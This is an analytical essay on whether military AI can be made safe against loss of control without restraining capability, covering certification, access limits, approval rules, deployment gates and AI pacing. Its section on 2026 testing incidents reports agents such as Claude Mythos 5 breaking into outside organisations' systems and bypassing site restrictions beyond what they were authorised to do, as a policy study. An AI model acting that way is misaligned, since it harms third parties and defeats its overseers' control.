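# Can loss-of-control safety for advanced AI be separated from capability restraint?

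## What would it mean to separate safety from restraint?

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Governments that build AI for their armed forces are rivals, but they share an interest in avoiding this because a system that escapes one country's army may also harm neighbouring countries. A government can promise other states that its military AI is safe against loss of control, or that it has held back from building or using AI as powerful as it could have. It is an open question whether military AI can be safe in this way without such restraint.

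The question becomes practical when a state refuses to let foreign inspectors near its military AI programme but might let its own authority examine the programme and report to other governments. The authority could issue a *safety certificate* stating that the programme follows agreed safety practices, or the government could make a *restraint declaration* stating that it has kept some capability within an agreed limit. Governments that would never sign the declaration might sign the certificate in good faith, provided that safety does not require them to give up the capability they want to keep. If it does, the certificate is in effect a restraint declaration.

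### Certifying a state instead of inspecting it

Proposals for international oversight of AI differ mainly in how closely outsiders can inspect. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes a range of options. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check that each state has adopted good rules and sometimes that it enforces them. Or inspectors could visit large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours an agency whose auditors could eventually run tests inside members' data centres.

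Military programmes are the hardest place to send such auditors. Even *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which argues for a new international AI organisation, concedes that states will hesitate to delegate authority over weaponised AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that states with weaker AI industries may use an international body to learn technical secrets, as scholars believe some did through the IAEA.

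Trager and colleagues propose a less intrusive scheme called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states by checking whether they had written the agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. Each state's own regulator would oversee firms and individual AI projects. Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits each state's system of aviation oversight and publishes the results. It does not ground aircraft itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar the airlines of a state that falls short. Under the AI scheme, certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

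The scheme covers only civilian AI and leaves out AI "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues put civilian AI first because private firms lead the field, civilian regulation looks feasible now, and arms control is slow and often fails. They hope the civilian regime will test processes that militaries might later accept. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack expect military systems to need "a distinct regulatory approach".

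Nobody appears to have published a military extension of the scheme, so any such version is hypothetical, but two parts of the original would work poorly in it. Trade pressure works on firms that want to export, but an army that builds a targeting system for its own use has no exports to lose. The IAIO's audits of national regulators would also be difficult, because a state that bars foreigners from its military programme may well bar them from its regulator's files too. Other governments would then have little more than the regulator's assurances.

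They would have few public documents to check that word against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence, partly because AI laws often exempt it (the EU AI Act is the clearest case) and partly because states frequently govern it through unpublished instruments. When outsiders find no rule, they cannot tell whether it is unpublished or doesn't exist. Afina and Paoli (2025) complain that details of how to implement military AI governance are "consistently missing".

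The nearest real precedent comes from allies. In February 2023, NATO began work on a certification standard to keep new AI and data projects across the alliance in line with international law and NATO's own norms (NATO, 2023). NATO's six principles for responsible use include reliability and governability. The precedent is limited, though, because allies have less to hide from one another than rivals do. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that states publish aspects of how they test military AI, which is a modest step that rivals could take (CNAS, 2024).

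Certification is meant to close the gap between what one party knows and what others can see. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, describe two common ways in which it fails: an organisation displays the certification symbol without following the certified practice, or the programme does not achieve its stated goals. An army, for example, might hold a certificate for a human-approval rule that its crews ignore. Or its crews might follow the rule and still lose control because approval requests arrive faster than anyone can consider them.

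### What the words cover

Loss of control has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which systems are outside anyone's control and there is "no clear path to regaining control". When a coding system recently wiped a production database against explicit instructions, the incident met the EU's definition but not the report's. In US defence documents, the phrase can mean an enemy taking over an autonomous weapon, or the theft of information.

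A certificate against loss of control is of little use until the parties agree on what "loss of control" means. For armed forces, the broader meaning is more useful because it covers failures well short of catastrophe. Under it, armed drones that keep attacking after their commander orders them home are out of control, even if they run out of fuel within the hour.

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when given the necessary tools, access and instructions. The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard lists military examples such as precision targeting in active conflicts, war-gaming, forecasting maintenance needs and logistical planning. Because this definition assumes access, a targeting model with no link to a weapon still has its capability, even though it cannot fire at anything. It lacks an *affordance*, which is a resource or opportunity to affect the world, such as a weapon interface,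 internet access or computing power. A *permission* sets what the system may do with its affordances, including which actions need human approval.

A capability is *latent* if a safety practice leaves it unused but the owner could restore it. Describing a latent capability includes saying how long it would take to restore. An army that has disabled a model's link to a weapon in software may be able to restore it in minutes. If the army never trained the model to find targets, adding that capability may take months.

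A *safety practice* is any measure meant to reduce the chance or the harm of loss of control, whatever its effect on capability. Limiting the definition to measures that don't reduce capability would assume that safety can be separated from restraint. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States announced in February 2023, contains several safety practices. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, they include rigorous testing across a system's lifecycle, the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, and senior-level review of high-consequence applications. The State Department described the guidelines as "non-legally binding" (Washington Times, 2023).

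*Capability restraint* is deliberately not building, or not using, AI capability that one could have. For example, an air force practises restraint if it could field autonomous interceptors but keeps them in the laboratory, but not if it lacks the engineers to build them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a version that concerns only use, in which the United States would demonstrate that it will not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, so that its adversaries have less reason to take extreme preventive action. Restraint of any sort is hard to practise alone. The usual reason, given in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is that a state holding back by itself may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

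### Carlsmith's three security factors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, separates safety from restraint in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). He names three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk from a given development. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

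Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together in a simple model that places AI systems on a single axis of power. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates both, and restraint stops the frontier from moving beyond the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave lined with slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp to melt the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight to find it (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until the way is clear (restraint).

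On this account, a developer does not need restraint when its safety range extends well beyond its frontier, but does when safety lags. Carlsmith explains in a later essay that safety progress takes time, so a developer that has not had enough time must either wait or proceed unsafely.

His illustration of a race between two countries shows why each would want to know what the other is doing. Suppose a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If its rival is rushing, the country has a strong argument for rushing too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the country may well prefer to wait even without a treaty. The figures are invented, but in a race with this structure, a believable certificate is valuable because what one government believes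 about the other can change what it does.

The model is less helpful for classifying particular measures. Carlsmith counts affordances as part of an AI system's power, yet he lists "restricting AI options for rogue behavior" under safety progress. If an army disconnects a planning system from its network, it has therefore both made safety progress and moved to a less powerful system. This hardly refutes the model, which he presents as a deliberate simplification, but measures that both improve safety and reduce power are the hard cases for a certifying authority.

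### Behaviour or power

People who think promises of safety and restraint can be separated say that safety is about how a system behaves and restraint is about how much it can do. A missile that goes where its crew aims it is both safer and more useful than one that wanders, so commanders have their own reasons to want obedient machines. A government can therefore make its AI more controllable, and tell its rivals so, without giving up anything it values. The testing that the Political Declaration recommends does not limit a system's capabilities. Safety progress may even lead to more capability, since it makes a given level of capability easier to reach safely.

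The reply is that the measures that work today do so by limiting what a system can do. Stix and colleagues wanted to give policymakers steps they could take immediately. They judged that how a system's own capabilities and propensities cause loss of control was still too poorly understood, so they focused on the system's surroundings. They advise asking whether each affordance is necessary for the task and granting the fewest permissions the task allows, both of which restrict what the system can do.

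Two other common supports for safety look similar. A *deployment gate* is a rule against training a system further, releasing it or deploying it until it meets a stated safety condition, and the owner forgoes the benefits until then. The *inability argument* is that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, so it holds only while the system stays weak. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and proposes internationally agreed limits on computation, legally binding in each signatory country. Aguirre would build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that the trade-offs of such strategies will be worse than their proponents hope.

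Some of this disagreement is about where to measure capability. If capability is a property of the model alone, removing a tool doesn't reduce it, and safety is separable from restraint almost by definition. A general is more likely to measure capability in the field, where even a perfect interceptor is useless if human approval takes thirty seconds and the incoming missile arrives in twenty. A rival government will also consider performance in the field, but it will want to know how quickly the approval step could be removed in a war. Defining capability cannot settle all of these questions, and it is more productive to examine safety practices one at a time.

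### Three tests, tried on a drone

A safety practice can be separable from capability restraint in three senses, and it can meet one without meeting another. It is *separable in kind* if it leaves the system's abilities in place. It is *separable in cost* if adopting it gives up little performance, speed or military advantage. Any such loss is its *safety cost*, and researchers often call the part that falls on a model's performance the *alignment tax*. The practice is *separable in proof* if a state can show compliance without revealing its capability or accepting a cap on it.

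An armed drone that picks out vehicles by itself could be fitted with an off-switch that its operator triggers by radio. The drone would still fly as far and recognise as many vehicles, so the switch looks separable in kind. But if the drone carries on when jamming blocks the signal, it has no off-switch until the jamming ends. If its designers make it turn for home instead, the switch becomes more dependable, but the drone loses the ability to work under jamming, which is a large part of the reason for making a drone autonomous.

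What the army gives up depends on the enemy. If the opponent has no jammers, the army only has to buy a receiver and carry a little extra weight, but the receiver may cause the mission to fail against a capable opponent. It also gives that opponent something to attack, since anyone who learns the stop code can bring down the fleet.

Proof is the hardest of the three. A national authority can film a drone obeying the stop command, but the film shows only one drone on one day, running whatever software its crew had loaded. To show that the whole fleet would obey in wartime, the authority would have to open the software and radio link to inspection, and a foreign engineer could then learn what the drone can do and how to jam it. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, presents mechanisms for checking whether a machine such as a military drone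 contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could command. A foreign government similarly needs to know whether the AI could override the switch. But some of the mechanisms involve inspecting the system, and the state refused foreign inspection at the start.

The state's own authority could inspect the switch and report that it works. Other governments would then rely on that authority's standards as well as its honesty, and *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, suggests that testing standards are likely to be uneven across states.

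A state's authority has little reason to lie about a safety practice that puts little burden on the state. But if the practice means giving up a real advantage, a false certificate benefits the state in the same way as a false declaration of restraint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for the possibility that governments might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

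## Do limits on autonomy and access take capability away?

Limits on what an AI system can access and what it may do without approval are the most readily available safety practices. An army can disconnect an AI planning system from a network today, even if no one understands how the system reasons. These limits also show most clearly why safety is hard to separate from capability restraint, because they leave the model unchanged but its owner can get less done with it.

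### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues base their advice on a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. The *deployment context* is the setting and the task together. Affordances determine what the system can reach in that setting, and permissions determine what it may do there. To see how the steps would work, suppose an army wants an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, to order spare parts for its trucks.

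The army's planners would start by asking whether the context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and complexity or lack of time could let the damage spread before anyone reacts. Ordering truck parts probably doesn't qualify. But the planners should also trace what else depends on the orders, partly by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If a second AI system schedules convoys from the same stock figures, one bad order could strand a brigade.

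They would then ask whether the agent needs each affordance for the task and what else it could do with it. The agent needs the stock database and the ordering system, but not the ability to open cloud-computing accounts, which Stix and colleagues warn would let a system allocate resources to itself.

Permissions further limit whatever access remains. The agent might be allowed to read every stock record but place orders only up to a set value, with an officer approving anything larger. This follows the computer security principle of "least privilege", which gives each user or program only the rights its job requires. Stix and colleagues recommend that the planners repeat the review at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They also warn that a more advanced system may persuade poorly informed users to grant it more access than it should have.

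Stix and colleagues set aside the model's own abilities and tendencies because researchers do not agree which abilities lead to loss of control, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how much of any of them is too much. For example, researchers dispute whether a system must be able to copy itself to escape its owners. Companies also define their warning thresholds differently. One of Anthropic's was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, while one of Google DeepMind's was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Separate thresholds for each ability could also miss a dangerous combination of several. An official can ask whether a system needs e-mail without settling any of these questions.

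Even for outside factors such as internet access, planners need some idea of how capable an agent is to judge what it might do, and the answer can change with each new model.

Stix and colleagues do not propose a blanket ban on military AI, so planners have to weigh each use. The one exception is direct control of nuclear weapons, which they say nobody should give to AI, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They name the military as a high-stakes setting, along with critical infrastructure and AI research itself, where limits raise the separate question of a pause. Within the military, a system in active use for targeting is high-stakes in their terms, but one that transliterates archive documents is not.

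Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, says that a serious threat of losing control would be "prohibitive to the usage" of advanced AI in the military. On this view, commanders have their own reason to care about control, because an army that refuses all limits gains no capability if it dares not use the system.

### Autonomy as a design choice

These limits are arguably different in kind from capability restraint because they don't change the model. A spending limit doesn't reduce the parts-ordering agent's knowledge of trucks, and an officer can easily raise the limit.

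Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang make the argument more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from an agent's capability and from the environment in which it works. Their scale has five levels, each named for the role that it leaves to the user:

- An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
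- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent.
- A *consultant* gives advice and preferences when the agent, now in the lead, asks for them.
- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches a risky step.
- An *observer* watches and can press an emergency stop.

A developer could build a very capable model into an agent at any of these levels of autonomy, because an agent can be good at a task without doing it alone.

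Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*. A third party would evaluate an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The idea is attractive for military AI because the limit concerns the human role, so a state could in principle certify that its targeting agents never operate above the approver level without revealing how well they find targets.

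But that would leave out half of the proposal. Feng and colleagues tie the permitted level of autonomy to the agent's capability, because autonomy that is safe for a less capable agent may be unsafe for a more capable one. A national authority that kept the agent's capability secret could certify only that a person approves certain actions, and foreign governments would have to guess whether that was enough.

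### What an approval step costs

An army buys a model as part of a whole system that has to gather information, decide and act in competition with an opponent's system, and much of the reason for using a machine is that it is fast and needs little supervision. Looking further ahead, Stix and colleagues concede that their limits "simultaneously limit what the AI system can actually do", which makes the system less useful. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen those limits as AI improves.

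How much an army loses depends partly on what share of an agent's actions need approval. In another invented example, an agent takes 200 actions in an hour of uninterrupted work, but must wait three minutes for an officer's approval on some of them. If 5% of actions need approval, the agent makes ten requests and waits 30 minutes, so an hour's work takes an hour and a half and throughput falls by a third. If 1% need approval, it waits six minutes and throughput falls by about 9%.

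| Share of actions needing approval | Requests | Waiting time | Time for the whole job | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 6 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes | 9% |
| 5% | 10 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 33% |
| 20% | 40 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 67% |
| 100% | 200 | 10 hours | 11 hours | 91% |

In general, the fraction of full speed that remains is 1 / (1 + Npd/T), where N is the number of actions, p the share that needs approval, d the delay for each approval and T the time the job takes without interruptions. With the numbers above, this comes to 1 / (1 + 10p). The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how well the designers choose which actions need approval. The agent loses little speed if only the few actions capable of serious harm need it, but drops to 1/11 of full speed if every action does.

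Faster approval also reduces the loss. If officers answer in 30 seconds, the 5% rule reduces throughput by about 8% instead of a third, although an officer who decides that quickly may not have understood the request.

Reviewing requests also takes up officers' time. If an officer spends the three minutes reading a request, one officer can handle 20 requests an hour, enough for three agents under the 5% rule or eleven under the 1% rule. An army running a thousand such agents would need more than 330 officers on duty at once under the 5% rule and about 90 under the 1% rule. In practice it would need more, because requests would arrive in bunches.

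The formula stops being useful when a late action is worthless. Suppose an agent defends a military network, and an intruder needs ten seconds to move from one computer to the next. The agent stops the intrusion if it isolates the infected computer within two seconds, but not if it has to wait three minutes for an officer. Cutting the wait to 30 seconds makes no difference. The army has lost more than a third of its throughput, because it no longer has a network defence that works against this intruder, even though the model is the same.

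The army could avoid this by giving approval in advance. A commander might authorise the agent to isolate any office computer for the next twelve hours, but never the servers that run air defence. The agent can still act quickly on most of the network, and the rule still applies where a mistake would do the most harm. But nobody reviews each decision to isolate an office computer, and if the intruder reaches the air-defence servers, the army must still wait for an officer.

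Approval rules therefore take away little capability when the dangerous actions are not the urgent ones. This is usually true of ordering truck parts, where a very large order can wait three minutes. In air defence, however, firing is the most dangerous action and cannot wait for approval.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how access can increase the risk. They happened during tests of cyber ability, in which testers give an agent a security challenge on a simulated network and turn off the filters that normally block misuse.

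UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran on seven AI models in July 2026. In ten of these runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations outside the test. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

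The institute had deliberately switched on internet access because agents needed it to download tools and the testers wanted to match what a capable human attacker could do. Such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that the company found in its own records. They involved seven test runs in which four different Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Nobody meant to give the models internet access, and their instructions said they had none, but an outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left the connection open.

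Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. It later scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. If a developer can be wrong about whether its own systems are online, a national authority could also be wrong when it certifies an army's systems.

It is debatable whether these were cases of loss of control. The agents acted against their testers' intentions, but the institute's staff could intervene once they knew. The first alert came three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour of it. Stix and colleagues would probably call the institute's case a "deviation", their term for an event that causes limited harm and is easy to contain. An army could not count on such a mild outcome if its agent had access to weapons.

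### What removing access prevented, and what it cost

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is hard to dispute, since an agent cannot break into a system it cannot reach. Access limits are valuable because they work even when the model misbehaves. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) requires test environments to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

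A permission is weaker if it exists only as an instruction. The institute had not specifically told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend. Instructions do help with some models. When Anthropic replayed parts of one incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

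Mythos 5 was harder to deter. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the institute's test and found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. An army that wants to rely on permissions would do better to enforce them in software the agent cannot alter.

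These replications also show that removing access changed neither the models' skills nor their readiness to misuse them. In Anthropic's own simulated test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did comparable things about 30% of the time. This is strong evidence that limiting access is separable from restraining capability, but it also means that the limit protects only while it is in place.

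The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says the question for policymakers is how a very capable model will behave when it has a hard goal, some autonomy and limits that its operators enforce imperfectly. Anthropic's incidents closely fit that description.

The British institute's new limits mainly delayed its testing. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and was able to resume most of its testing about two months later, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This may also have a lasting effect, because without the open internet testers can underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model, which is why the institute had allowed access. When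 it tightened its controls, the institute aimed to keep tests as realistic as it could, and it has also introduced live monitoring of its tests.

AI companies have also found substitutes for live internet access. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web instead. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions. A model can still read plenty in a stored copy but can't submit real forms, so for many purposes the developer should lose little capability.

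Military work offers fewer substitutes of this kind. A stored copy of the web would suit an agent that summarises foreign newspapers, as long as the news need not be fresh, but an agent that redirects a convoy or jams a radar has to act on the real one. Access limits that take away little capability in testing and training may therefore take away more in the field.

The capability lost to these limits is also likely to grow as models improve. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Access that is safe for one generation of models may be unsafe for the next, so an army that keeps its agents equally safe may have to tighten the limits just as the agents become good enough to make wider access valuable.

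### Limits that come off in hours

Access limits leave a model's abilities in place as latent capability, which can be used once the limits are lifted. An officer can raise the parts agent's spending limit in seconds, while connecting an isolated planning system to a live command network might take hours or days.

The technical work is only part of the delay. An army that has always required a person to approve its agents' actions has no procedures, trained crews or test results for letting them act alone, and its commanders might need months to trust them. An army that rehearses without the limits every spring could switch almost at once.

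A state gives up little capability by accepting a limit that it can lift within hours. In peacetime the limit reduces throughput somewhat and takes up some officers' time, but in a war the army can remove it and use the full capability. This supports the view that safety is separable from restraint. However, such a limit gives almost no reassurance to a rival government that fears a surprise attack, because the state could lift it overnight.

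Nuclear arms control has faced the same trade-off. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their countries' strategic missiles at each other, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither government could see whether the other had done so. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 was far more demanding. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991, and each side's inspectors checked the other's work. Each government gave up weapons it could not quickly rebuild and got solid reassurance in return. Storing warheads away from their missiles falls somewhere in between, since reversing it takes longer than changing a target and the other side has some chance of noticing.

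Changing the targets still helped guard against accidents. The United States set its missiles to fall in the open ocean, so an accidental launch would probably not have destroyed a Russian city. How fast a crew could restore the old targets didn't affect this protection, because a missile launched by accident would go wherever it was aimed at the time.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If an army's agent malfunctions, the limits in force at the time determine how much harm it can do, even if the army could have lifted them the next day. Reversible limits can therefore protect neighbouring countries against loss of control, even though those countries can learn almost nothing from them about the army's power to attack on purpose. This is a good reason to treat a safety certificate and a restraint declaration as different promises.

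But the army is most likely to lift the limits in a crisis. Its agents would then have the widest access and the least supervision when a malfunction could start or widen a war. Opponents of taking nuclear missiles off alert similarly worry that each side may rush to restore readiness before the other does, and that the rush can look like preparation for an attack. Two armies removing approval rules from their AI systems could alarm each other in the same way, if either could see what the other was doing.

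A certificate that covers only peacetime settings would therefore lapse when neighbouring countries needed it most. A state could offer more by promising to keep certain limits in force during a war. That promise is easy to make for limits that barely affect fighting, such as keeping the parts agent from opening cloud accounts. But an army that promises to keep a human approval step for decisions that must be made within seconds is giving up a capability it would want in battle, so that part of its safety certificate is a restraint declaration.

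## Is a safety condition on training or release a pause in effect?

An army with limited access to a model can still use it for some purposes, but under a deployment gate it may not have the model at all until the safety condition is met. The people who write the rule often do not know how long that will take.

### If-then commitments

Many safety conditions on AI training or release are *if-then commitments*. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it this way in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

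Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model to the public only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that help from it. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. It would therefore have to stop before building such a model, so Karnofsky expects development to pause once tests show that a model is getting close to this capability.

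People who disagree about the future of AI can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year thinks it will soon require strong protections, while others think such models will never arrive and expect it to require little more than the tests.

A safety condition becomes a pause when the capability is ready before the mitigation it requires, and the pause lasts until the mitigation is ready. Suppose an army decides that no swarm of more than fifty armed drones may fly until it has obeyed a recall order under heavy jamming. The swarm software will be ready in June. If the engineers solve recall in March, the army pays for their work but loses no time. If they solve it in December, the army waits six months. If they never solve it, the condition is in effect a ban on large swarms, even though the army didn't intend one.

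A rival therefore can't tell how much restraint a gate involves by reading it. If two armies adopted the same rule about swarms, the one with better engineers might fly its swarm a year before the other.

In 2023 some supporters of if-then commitments recommended them as a better kind of pause. They argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of what should end it, so the rule might as well include that condition, and that anyone who can't name one wants a permanent stop. Critics replied that the condition was missing in the most important case, because nobody knew what test could show that a model able to escape human control was safe.

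### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

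Anthropic's safeguards were not late at first. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. They include classifiers that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's policy had pushed it to build these safeguards, and the models still went on sale.

Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, and came to think it might be unable to meet them alone. It cites a report in which RAND, a US research institute, judges that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that had promised to wait for such security would have to wait until someone could build it.

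Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the promise, citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. The policy turns the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

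Anthropic also found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

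Some conditional promises to delay survive in an appendix:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate the work of top research teams, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
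- If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the appendix omits the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures. Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), partly fills this gap. It says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but does not commit to it.

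Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version extended this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They disliked the 2026 change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They also report Anthropic's worry that the old rule gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

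Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and could afford, and withdrew its promise to wait for ones it might not be able to build. This is good evidence that a safety condition is separable from capability restraint only while it is easy to meet. A government has at least as much reason to behave this way, because it fears falling behind a military rival more than a company fears losing customers. It could still copy the appendix and promise to delay if its rivals do, but it would then need to know what is happening in their military programmes.

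### Pacing

Within seven months Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for a slowdown. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

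He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to make each model safe, evaluators inside the companies would confirm that it was safe, and governments would coordinate the pace. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Today's models show it, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

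Deliberately delaying a model is temporary capability restraint. A company that could have a model in March but deliberately takes until September goes without it for six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) similarly defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he proposes a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company that finishes a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The government could also block a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally,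 if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and announced a six-week delay, which news reports and specialists described differently. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay applied to the model's release and that Amodei might extend it if safety and security had not progressed enough by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, called it a pause on general release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, treated it as a delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The difference matters because a company can use a finished model itself while holding back its release, but can't use a model it hasn't trained.

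Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled several of these measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds the group's estimate for a cap on the computing power used for capability research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with capability research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
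| 60–90 day wait of the same kind | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | About a year to runaway self-improvement |

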